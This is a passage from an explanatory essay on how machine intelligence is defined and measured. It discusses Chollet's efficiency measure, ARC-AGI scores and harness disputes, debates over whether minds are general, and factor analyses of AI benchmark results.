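Legg and Hutter deliberately ignored how much computing power an agent uses. In their view, a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Yudkowsky disagrees and measures intelligence by dividing what a mind achieves by the resources it uses. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a third measure in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, based on how much a system had to know and practise before it could do something new.

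In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

where difficulty means how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Chollet then averages over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose two programs learn to play a new card game equally well, and the difficulty is 20 bits for both. One program started with 10 bits of useful knowledge and gained 30 bits from practice, so it scores 20/40, or 0.5. The other started with 100 bits and needed another 100, so it scores 0.1. A company can't buy a high score by giving its program more knowledge or practice, because both make the lower half of the fraction bigger.

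This deals with a weakness in Yudkowsky's measure, which couldn't separate an engineer's own ability from what she inherited from other people. In Chollet's formula, her schooling counts as experience. In practice, though, nobody can measure a person's knowledge in bits. Chollet defines his quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so they can't be calculated exactly either, and they depend on a reference machine. He thinks it makes more sense to measure intelligence over the range of tasks people can do than over all computable environments.

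Chollet designed his own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, so that everyone would start with the same knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rules rely only on basic ideas, such as objects and counting, that everyone is supposed to have. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the contest built around the tests.

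The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was harder for machines. Every puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public, while the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24%. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the first version, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

A system can score high without being general. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small model that the company designed for these puzzles and trained only on them, using one graphics chip for about four hours. The company reports that the model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Under Chollet's definition, the model's practice on similar puzzles should count against it, but the percentage isn't adjusted for that practice.

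Other programs look for the shortest description of each puzzle, in line with Occam's razor, without training on large amounts of data. One of them, CompressARC, solved roughly 20 to 34% of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that a program with no neural network scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. So preferring short descriptions helps with unfamiliar puzzles, but these programs also contain useful hints from their designers and still fail most of the time.

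### One model, two scores

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a test of acting in new environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's picture of an agent exploring an unknown environment.

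Humans solved all 135 games, while every leading AI model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. These percentages don't show how many games a model finished. Its score on each level is

(human moves / model's moves)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. ARC Prize planned to stop a model at about that point, so scores below 1% mean that the models failed nearly every level, rather than finishing them slowly.

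Scores rose quickly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in March with 0.37%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Both results are for the same model but with different harnesses, the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory, which keeps its earlier reasoning between moves and shortens the record when it gets too long.

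The two headline figures also come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does before each move, but the gap remains when the setting is the same.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory system |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's memory system, extra thinking made almost no difference. With the standard harness it helped a lot, perhaps because the model had to work out again what it had already understood. OpenAI's memory system was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

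OpenAI had already complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with the same two memory features, compared with its official 7.8%. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's title claims only a tripling, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

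Chollet replied that a harness built for the test is unfair, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable if the company reports them and their cost. A harness built for the test can contain its builder's knowledge of the games. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In July, several teams on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reported scores of 99 or 100% with their own harnesses, but on public games that they could study beforehand.

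People who take the test remember their earlier moves and why they made them, so 99.9% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people, while 62.7% is fairer for comparing it with other models tested under the same conditions. The difference illustrates the exception Hanson allows for artificial restrictions, since removing one limit on memory improved the model's results on many different games.

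ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a model makes during a game but not the practice it had before, so neither figure is a score on Chollet's original formula. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, so it could have trained the model on similar ones. The Decoder compares Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 could state a game's rules before its first move when the rules were common, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

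ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning, and both explanations may be partly right. OpenAI also released Astra months after the games became public, so the same doubt applies to its score. Still, Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which is impressive whatever it was trained on. To compare Astra's efficiency, in Chollet's sense, with a person's, ARC Prize would need to know how many similar games it was trained on.

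### What a ranking leaves open

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work. In late October 2026, the news site EconoTimes reported on Astra's two scores and noted that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from real jobs. Two models could rank in a different order under each definition, just as the ranking of agents A and B reversed.

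Once people agree on the environments, the weights and what counts as part of the system, the formula defines a score for every system, even if nobody can calculate it exactly, and any two systems can be compared. Those initial choices can't be derived from mathematics alone.

A score of this kind also doesn't require abilities to correlate. *g* summarises the correlations psychologists found among human test scores, but Legg and Hutter's formula would produce a number even if success in one environment didn't predict success in another. Agent A got its 0.241 by doing very well in one environment and badly in two.

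A high score also doesn't have to come from a single underlying ability. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a person in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that they would count such a machine as highly intelligent if it succeeded in a huge range of environments, regardless of how it worked. Leike and Hutter proved that a table can come as close as you like to AIXI's score by listing what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise up to a late enough turn. This works because their version of the formula gives later rewards less and less weight.

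Nobody could build such a table, because with ten possible observations a turn, twenty turns already require about 10²⁰ entries. But if it existed, it would score almost as high as any agent can, even though it would be almost pure content, in Hanson's sense, with hardly any architecture.

Hanson and Yudkowsky could therefore accept the formula, choose the same reference machine and agree on every score, and still disagree about whether one project could suddenly improve its AI at everything. To test that, researchers would have to change one part of an agent and see whether its results improved in most environments. Legg and Veness did something similar on a small scale with MC-AIXI. Letting it learn a more complex model of its world seemed to stop helping after a point, but its average score kept rising as they let it simulate more possible futures before each move. That single change raises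 the average over thousands of environments, though it mainly takes computing power, which other projects can buy too.

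## Is any mind general, or only suited to familiar problems?

Whether people count as general depends on which problems you have in mind. LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly about this in December 2025. According to The Decoder, LeCun told a podcast, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

LeCun used chess as an example of how specialized human minds are. A player has to look ahead through a branching tree of possible moves, but human memory can hold very little of it, so computers beat even the best players. Hassabis saw chess as evidence that human minds are general. He found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

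Losing to a program shows that people are bad at chess, but a mind can be mediocre at many tasks and still be general. Chess is also weak evidence for Hassabis, because people designed it for people to play, so it is hardly a random example of an unfamiliar problem. The 747 is stronger evidence for him, since nothing in the lives of early humans resembled designing a jet, although its engineers relied on knowledge that many others had handed down.

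### Unlimited time and paper

Hassabis argues that a brain could in principle learn anything computable because brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation any other computer can.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, answered him in their 2026 paper. They deny his charge of confusing general with universal intelligence, and think humans have neither. They doubt that brains are Turing machines, even approximately. But they argue that if brains are, people still have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

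Practical limits matter a great deal. With enough paper, a patient person could follow a chess program's instructions by hand and play as well as the program. But if the program examines a million positions before each move and the person examines one a minute, each move will take her nearly two years. She can therefore play superhuman chess in Hassabis's sense, but not in any real tournament.

His sense of "general" is also too broad. A home computer from the 1980s, given unlimited memory and time, could run any program, including one that learns. If that makes a system general, generality can't distinguish a brilliant mind from a dull one.

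LeCun's standard has the opposite fault, because nothing could meet it. There are about 18 billion billion ways to colour the 64 squares of a chessboard black or white, and a typical rule that sorts these colourings into "yes" and "no" needs one bit for each. If a brain has 100 trillion connections and each stores 32 bits, such a rule would fill nearly 6,000 brains. So people can learn almost none of the possible rules, even for something as small as a chessboard. But almost all of those rules are gigantic lists with no pattern, which nobody would want to learn.

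Goldfeder and colleagues say that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots, but some are easy to find. If you rearrange the dots in a thousand scans of handwritten digits, in the same way for every scan, no information is lost, but people will struggle to tell a 3 from a 7. A simple program that ignores which dots are neighbours will learn from the scrambled scans as easily as from the originals. Human vision relies on neighbouring points belonging together, as they nearly always do outside such experiments. People could still write the program, much as they built sonar although they can't echolocate like bats.

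### Three mushrooms

The no free lunch theorem makes LeCun's point precise. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a version of it for search methods in 1997. A version for learning can be shown with an example. Someone has eaten a brown mushroom safely and has to guess whether two more brown mushrooms are safe. Each could be safe or unsafe, so there are four possibilities. The table shows how many of the two guesses are right under each of three rules.

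| The two new mushrooms | "Same as the first" | "Opposite of the first" | "Second safe, third poisonous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe, poisonous | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Poisonous, safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Poisonous, poisonous | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all four possibilities are equally likely, every rule is right half the time, because any guess about a mushroom is right in exactly two of the four rows. Even after a thousand safe mushrooms, if all possible worlds are equally likely, the next one is poisonous in half of the remaining worlds. Someone who learns from experience therefore does no better on average than someone who always expects the opposite of what has happened so far.

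The usual reply is that the actual world is far from an even mix. Suppose mushrooms that look alike usually are alike, so both new ones are safe 85% of the time and each of the other three possibilities occurs 5% of the time. The rule "same as the first" is now right 90% of the time, "opposite of the first" is right 10% of the time, and the third rule is still right 50% of the time.

An even mix of all possible problems would be almost pure noise. Of all possible sequences of 100 yes-or-no answers, fewer than one in a million can be produced by a program shorter than 80 bits. Real sequences, such as whether the sun is up at each hour or whether a dropped cup falls, are far more regular than most of these. A method that looks for regularities can therefore do well on a very wide range of real problems, even though it has no advantage on average across all possible ones.

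Hassabis accepts that finite systems have to specialise to some degree, so the remaining disagreement is about how widely a system's assumptions can apply. The theorem doesn't help answer that question. The assumption that similar things behave similarly is useful for mushrooms, tides and grammar, while the assumption that chains of amino acids fold in certain ways is useful only for proteins. The theorem doesn't distinguish between them, because both fail in some imaginable worlds, but the first is far more general in the actual world.

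The theorem is no reason to prefer a collection of specialists over a single generalist either. A thousand tools with a rule for choosing between them are also a method, so averaged over all possible problems they would be right half the time too.

### An alternative to AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They claim that human intelligence is specialised but still very useful, so an AI doesn't have to be general to be powerful. They add that a definition of AGI based on human abilities shouldn't be called general, and that it leaves out valuable things humans can't do.

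They then set three conditions for a goal: it must be achievable, it must be consistent with its own wording, and progress towards it must be measurable. A definition that covers every computable task fails the first condition. Definitions that ask for the abilities of a well-educated adult fail the second, and so does Chollet's, because he grants that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, fails the third in their view because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

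The second condition is mostly a complaint about the word "general." A company that wanted to match a well-educated adult could drop the word and carry on as before. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because a wrong idea of generality can lead researchers to copy humans when they could aim higher.

Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialising more on resources. If an AI spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat it. This would follow if the tasks had nothing in common, but when tasks overlap, effort spent on one also counts towards others. A child who learns to read, for example, doesn't have to learn each book separately. Goldfeder's team grants that training on several tasks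 can help when they share a structure, but warns that it can also do harm when the tasks compete for space in the same network, an effect researchers call negative transfer.

They cite AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a specialist that far outperformed earlier methods. They also point to large models that use only some of their parts for each query, and conclude that even apparently general models work best by specialising internally. AlphaFold shows that a specialist can be the best tool for one job, which few people would dispute. The second example could equally support Hassabis, since one training process produces all those parts.

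They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI, in place of AGI. An SAI can learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

This goal is itself very general, even though the proposal argues against generality. A machine that could learn to outperform people at plumbing, surgery, diplomacy and everything else they do would count as AGI to most people who use the term. It would also exceed several of the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues reject.

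SAI has the same measurement problem. Nobody can time how fast a system learns every possible task, so the ranking would again depend on which tasks are chosen, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. But like Chollet's measure, theirs gives no credit for memorising the answers to a fixed list of tasks.

### Tooby's iron law

The anthropologist John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, had come to a similar view by studying evolved minds. Tooby (2015) writes in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He concludes that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to discover, and that intelligence won't appear just because computers get big enough.

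Tooby thinks evolution built the mind out of "idiot savants", programs that are brilliant in one area and hopeless elsewhere. One handles spatial relations, another facial expressions, another the risk of infection. Adding more programs widens the range of problems the mind can handle, but the mind then has to use each one only where it helps and translate between programs that store information differently. Tooby learned how badly this coordination can fail when he was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra and his terror of falling conflicted with his need to keep climbing to safety.

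The iron law is exactly true for guessing rules in an even mix of worlds. The rule "same as the first" gains as much when both new mushrooms are safe as it loses when both are poisonous. In the actual world, the losses may fall on situations that almost never arise, and then the law barely matters.

Even for real programs, being good at one task has to make performance on others worse only if the program takes up space another one needs or runs when it shouldn't. Learning long division doesn't make a child worse at recognising faces. And if people differed mainly through trade-offs between abilities, there would hardly be a positive manifold. Tooby could answer that his law is about programs, and that some people have better versions of all of them. That is a fair defence, but it leaves room for something that improves them all.

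Choosing which program to use is also a task, and every problem a mind meets requires it. Tooby could say that each program has its own narrow trigger, as a smoke alarm does. That explanation works for infection and falling, which have recognisable signs, but less well for a new kind of tax or a broken spacecraft, where somebody has to work out what sort of problem it is before any familiar program applies.

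By Tooby's own account, one general process, natural selection, produced all the idiot savants, just as it produced every finch's beak. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to do this, and LeCun hopes machines can do something similar much faster by learning.

### One way of learning or many tools?

LeCun agrees with Hanson that no single general ability explains human competence. He and his co-authors describe human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities and recommend building AI from specialised modules, which fits Hanson's view. But Hanson expects people to build and improve the modules piece by piece, while LeCun wants machines to learn broad knowledge of the world first and then pick up each skill quickly.

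In a talk that Language Log transcribed, LeCun called for systems that build a model of the world from what they see, learn everyday physics from video, and use the model to plan. His preferred design is the "joint-embedding predictive architecture", or JEPA. A program that tries to predict every pixel of the next frame in a film of a windy street will waste most of its computation on leaves, whose movements are largely random. JEPA turns each frame into a compact summary and predicts the next summary, which can include the cars and leave out the leaves. The learning is self-supervised, meaning that nobody has to label the film, because what happens next supplies the right answer.

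The contrast with Hanson is imperfect. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the idea of one dominant model or architecture, and think fast adaptation will need a variety of systems arranged in a hierarchy. They say SAI doesn't require JEPA, though they find the case for such designs persuasive. LeCun himself has committed to JEPA, and now runs AMI Labs, which shares its initials with "Advanced Machine Intelligence", the name he prefers to AGI.

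Language models learn without labels too, but LeCun doesn't think they can lead to human-level intelligence. One of his reasons is that they produce text piece by piece, so mistakes build up. If each word had a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 100-word answer would be right only 37% of the time, and a 1,000-word answer almost never. This calculation assumes that the model can't notice and correct a mistake. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3, where a game takes many moves, suggests that the best models either recover from such mistakes or rarely make them.

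LeCun repeated his view at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, the month of Astra's result. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he called language models very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. Astra's score doesn't refute him, because simple games on a grid don't test the understanding of physical things that he thinks these models lack, but his description of the models as "very limited" is harder to defend.

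Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). So his quarrel with LeCun was about what a brain, or a machine built on the right principles, could eventually learn, not about whether existing systems were already general.

Goldfeder and colleagues say that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. But the two could be copies of one learning system, trained differently. A team that found a better way of learning could then improve both, along with every other specialist it trained the same way. Hanson would expect the improvement to help with one task or the other, and seldom both.

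## Do AI systems' scores rise and fall together?

If one way of learning produces most of what AI models can do, a model that does well on one benchmark should tend to do well on the others. Researchers have tested this with the method Spearman used on schoolchildren, treating models as pupils and benchmarks as tests. They have mostly found positive correlations and a common factor that accounts for more of the variation in scores than *g* does in people. But unlike pupils in a class, the models in these studies may be years apart in age, and the largest may be a thousand times the size of the smallest. Those differences alone could make scores rise and fall together.

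### How many factors?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The team included Andrew Conway, who helped develop process overlap theory, and José Hernández-Orallo, who designed the C-test. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting how a text continues). Like Thurstone's separate abilities, these factors correlated with one another. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.51 and 0.43. He also notes that the three-factor model fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards, which is unsurprising with only 29 models.

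David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied many more models in 2024. According to Kearns, they began with 3,862 from a public leaderboard and cut them to 591, partly by removing near-duplicates. One general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores on twelve tests. They had first tried to group the tests by human abilities, such as reasoning about new problems and knowledge of numbers, but that grouping didn't fit the data. They thought the factor showed achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little sign of reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

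Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even larger factor. It accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They compared the real scores with random ones and kept only factors larger than chance would produce, which left one. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used a similar comparison and kept up to three factors, the first of which explained almost 70% of the variation. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, mentions another study that applied a looser rule to 60 models and 44 benchmarks and found eight factors. The number of factors therefore depends on the tests and the rule as well as on the models.

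The choice of tests also affects how general the first factor looks. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their scores on one test, shape puzzles shown as pictures, correlated only 0.09 with that average. Ten models are too few to show that the two are unrelated, but the result suggests that a factor computed from popular benchmarks may not extend to abilities those benchmarks leave out.

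### Four imaginary models

Suppose a researcher tests two models from one year and two from a later year on maths and writing.

| Model | Maths | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier year, first model | 20 | 30 |
| Earlier year, second model | 30 | 20 |
| Later year, first model | 70 | 80 |
| Later year, second model | 80 | 70 |

Within each year, the model that is better at maths is worse at writing, so the correlation is −1. When the researcher pools all four models, the average score is 50 in both skills. To get the correlation, she multiplies each model's distance from the average in maths by its distance from the average in writing, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared distances for one skill, which is the same for both. The first model is 30 below average in maths and 20 below in writing, which gives 600. The other three models also give 600 each, for a total of 2,400.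 The squared distances add up to 2,600 for each skill. The pooled correlation is 2,400 / 2,600, or 0.92, and a single factor accounts for 96% of the variation.

That factor shows that the later models are better at both skills. It doesn't show that improving a model's maths would also improve its writing, and within each year the evidence suggests the opposite. Similarly, among pupils aged 4 to 18, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age.

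A researcher can do something similar with models by subtracting the score expected for each model's release date from its actual score. In the imaginary case, every model is then five points above average on one skill and five below on the other, so the correlation returns to −1, but this does not happen with real models.

### What remains after removing date and size

Three researchers have made such an adjustment. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks, which cover exam questions, school maths, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. Zhu used a July 2026 leaderboard of 421 configurations, which counts a model twice if it was run at two levels of reasoning effort. Of these, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work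 or tasks that require tools. Kearns used 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, and adjusted for model size instead of date.

| Study | What the researcher removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Trend with release date | First component explains 90% of all variation | 77% |
| Zhu | Trend with release date | First factor explains 74.5% of shared variation | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Effect of model size | Average correlation between tasks is 0.64 | 0.48 |

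The percentages in the first two rows aren't comparable. Krakauer's is a share of all the differences between scores, while Zhu's is a share only of what three factors together explain. But the figure in every row falls and stays well above zero. In Krakauer's data, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71. So among models of about the same date or size, one that does better on one benchmark still tends to do better on the rest. Kearns's average of 0.48 is roughly what a factor as strong as human *g* would produce.

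These adjustments can't remove everything that models from the same source have in common. A well-funded company may have better data, engineers and computers than a small one in the same month. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and linked about 9% of the variation in scores to who had submitted the model and about 40% to its size. They also point out that many entries are modified copies of a few original models, so the entries are far from independent.

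Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the answers. The structure that fitted the correlations worst treated each benchmark as measuring a wholly separate ability, so that answers on one would be unrelated to answers on another. A single general factor fitted better, and a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark fitted better still. This last structure also predicted answers that the researchers had held back most accurately. It resembles Spearman's theory of school marks and, like that theory, does not establish what the general factor is.

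### Is size a distortion or a cause?

Kearns concludes that the general factor is an illusion produced by model size. Before adjusting for size, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation in the 19 tasks, and size explained nearly half of the differences in that factor. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, three main factors replaced the single large one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

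However, Kearns also stretched the scores near the top and bottom of the scale, so that going from 90% to 95% correct counts for nearly four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. When Kearns did this without including size, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with both changes. Stretching the scores was enough to break up the factor, so the result isn't evidence that size was responsible.

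The factor could still be real even if it were strongly linked to size. A bigger network can store more and carry out more complicated calculations, so size may be one of the broad causes that Scott Alexander compares to steroids. Subtracting its effect helps show what else makes models good, but doesn't rule out size as a cause.

Any project with enough money can build a bigger model, so size matters less to the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky than the correlation that remains among models of equal size. That correlation might come from a better method of learning, which one team could keep to itself, or from more good training data, which others could also collect. Scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

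### Did the general factor decline?

Krakauer argues that AI models became more general and then less so. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for those released in the next six months, and 64% for those released after that. He attributes the fall to companies starting to build models specialised for long reasoning, programming and tool use.

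The three figures come from groups of eight, seven and four models. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.90 in the first group and 0.73 in the second. With eight models, a measured correlation of 0.90 between two tests is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98. With seven models, 0.73 is compatible with a true correlation from about zero to 0.96. The figure from four models is even weaker evidence. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component explained at least 64% of the variance about one time in twenty, and with only four models it would do so more often.

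Some of the decline in correlations may have come from tests becoming too easy, rather than from specialisation. Average performance on the five main benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the first two groups. When nearly every model scores above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are largely due to luck or faulty questions, and luck on one test doesn't predict luck on another. The correlations then fall even if the models are as general as ever.

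Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Krakauer reports that all 28 correlations between six benchmarks are positive, but six benchmarks have only 15 pairs. He seems to have confused this set with a set of eight, which has 28. The range he gives, 0.42 to 0.96, also applies to the set of eight. In the set of six, a programming test and a hard exam correlate at just 0.04. He also says that 42% of the cells in his table of scores are filled, but 246 of the 546 are, which is 45%. These mistakes don't affect the fall from 90% to 77%, but the 0.04 shows that the correlations aren't uniformly strong.

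A more serious problem is that his method for showing that abilities trade off against one another would produce negative correlations even if they didn't. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the first component in these data is close to a plain average of the five scores. Once you subtract a model's average from its scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests that vary equally, the average correlation must then be −0.25.

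Only the pattern among the pairs is informative. Competition maths still correlated 0.59 with graduate science, and school maths correlated 0.53 with programming. These correlations suggest two clusters of related skills below the general factor, as in the layered model of human abilities.

### Leaked answers

Many of the questions and answers in AI benchmarks are on the internet, and companies train their models on huge amounts of internet text. A model whose training text included a test may get high marks from memory, a problem that school exams mostly avoid. Kearns lists this contamination among the main reasons to distrust benchmark scores, along with mistakes in the answers and selective reporting by companies.

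Contamination can make a general factor look stronger or weaker. Suppose four equally able models would each score 60 on two tests. If two of them have seen the answers to both tests and gain 20 points on each, scores on the two tests correlate perfectly. If instead one model has seen only the answers to the first test and another only the answers to the second, and each gains 20 points on the test it has seen, the correlation is −0.33.

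Adjusting for date helps only partly, because models from the same month may have been trained on different material. Factor analysis can't solve the problem by itself, since it uses only the scores. A better check is to change the questions. Kearns mentions studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores a lot. A model that can do the arithmetic should score about as well with new names.

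### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single number even though few models have taken all the same tests. Zhu describes the approach in a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues as stitching 38 benchmarks together into one scale for 179 models. The method gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D. The expected score is

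1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose a is 1 for both an easy test and a hard one. Model A scores 50% on the easy test and hasn't taken the hard one. Model B scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. Model C scores 88% on the hard test and hasn't taken the easy one. If we set the easy test's difficulty at 0, A's capability is 0, B's is 2, the hard test's difficulty is 2, and C's capability is 4. We can now compare A with C, even though they took no test in common, and predict that A would score about 12% on the hard test.

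This solves a problem, because researchers stop using old tests once they become too easy. But the link between A and C depends entirely on B. Suppose the easy test is in maths, the hard one is in law, and B is unusually poor at law. The law test will then seem harder than it is, and C will get too much credit for passing it. With dozens of benchmarks and many models, such errors partly cancel out, unless most models share the same strengths and weaknesses.

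A single number also hides each model's profile. A model that is excellent at programming but poor at everything else can get the same overall score as one that is fairly good at everything. Zhu measured how much information is lost by leaving out each benchmark in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks based on paid work and tool use, three factors predicted scores better than one, but the improvement was only about 4% of the variation in scores. This was the result with simple linear methods; with methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted better than three. A single number therefore seems to lose fairly little information for predicting an average model's score, though it could be badly wrong about an unusual model.

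### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses a different scale. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming and research, and give the same tasks to a model. They then fit a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

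For example, a model might complete 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours. The curve treats each doubling of time as an equal step. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so the halfway point comes after two, and the model has a 50% horizon of one hour. That hour is how long the task takes people, and the model may finish it in two minutes. The model fails half of such tasks, so no one can rely on it for them. At 80% reliability, its horizon is 15 minutes.

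This scale measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while the Epoch index infers difficulty from how other AI models did. An hour of human work is easier to picture than a capability of 4. But human time is a poor guide to a task's difficulty for a machine when what is hard for people differs from what is hard for machines. For example, multiplying long numbers on paper takes people hours, but a computer can do the same calculation almost instantly.

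One test that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted is a game of searching boxes for hidden tokens without looking in the same place twice. On a hard version with pictures, people working from memory scored 0.88 out of 1. Several models released in 2025 scored close to zero, even though they had a full record of their earlier moves. When the researchers added a text description to the pictures, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99, so it could work out where to search but had trouble reading the pictures. A horizon measured on programming tasks would not reveal this weakness.

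The time horizon also averages over different kinds of tasks. If a model can do four-hour programming tasks but fails at fifteen-minute tasks of other kinds, its overall horizon depends on how many of each METR includes. Someone has to choose this mixture, as with Legg and Hutter's formula.

### A checklist of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose reporting an AI's score on each ability as well as its total. They define an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the layered model of Cattell, Horn and Carroll. They divide human ability into ten broad parts, including general knowledge, maths, reasoning about new problems, and long-term memory, and each part counts for a tenth of the total score.

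A model's scores in each area are more useful than its total score. A model with full marks in nine of ten areas would score 90% even if it couldn't store new memories. That sounds close to a well-educated adult, but an employee who forgot every morning what she had learned the day before would struggle in most jobs. A missing ability can reduce a mind's usefulness by a tenth or take away most of it, depending on how many tasks need that ability.

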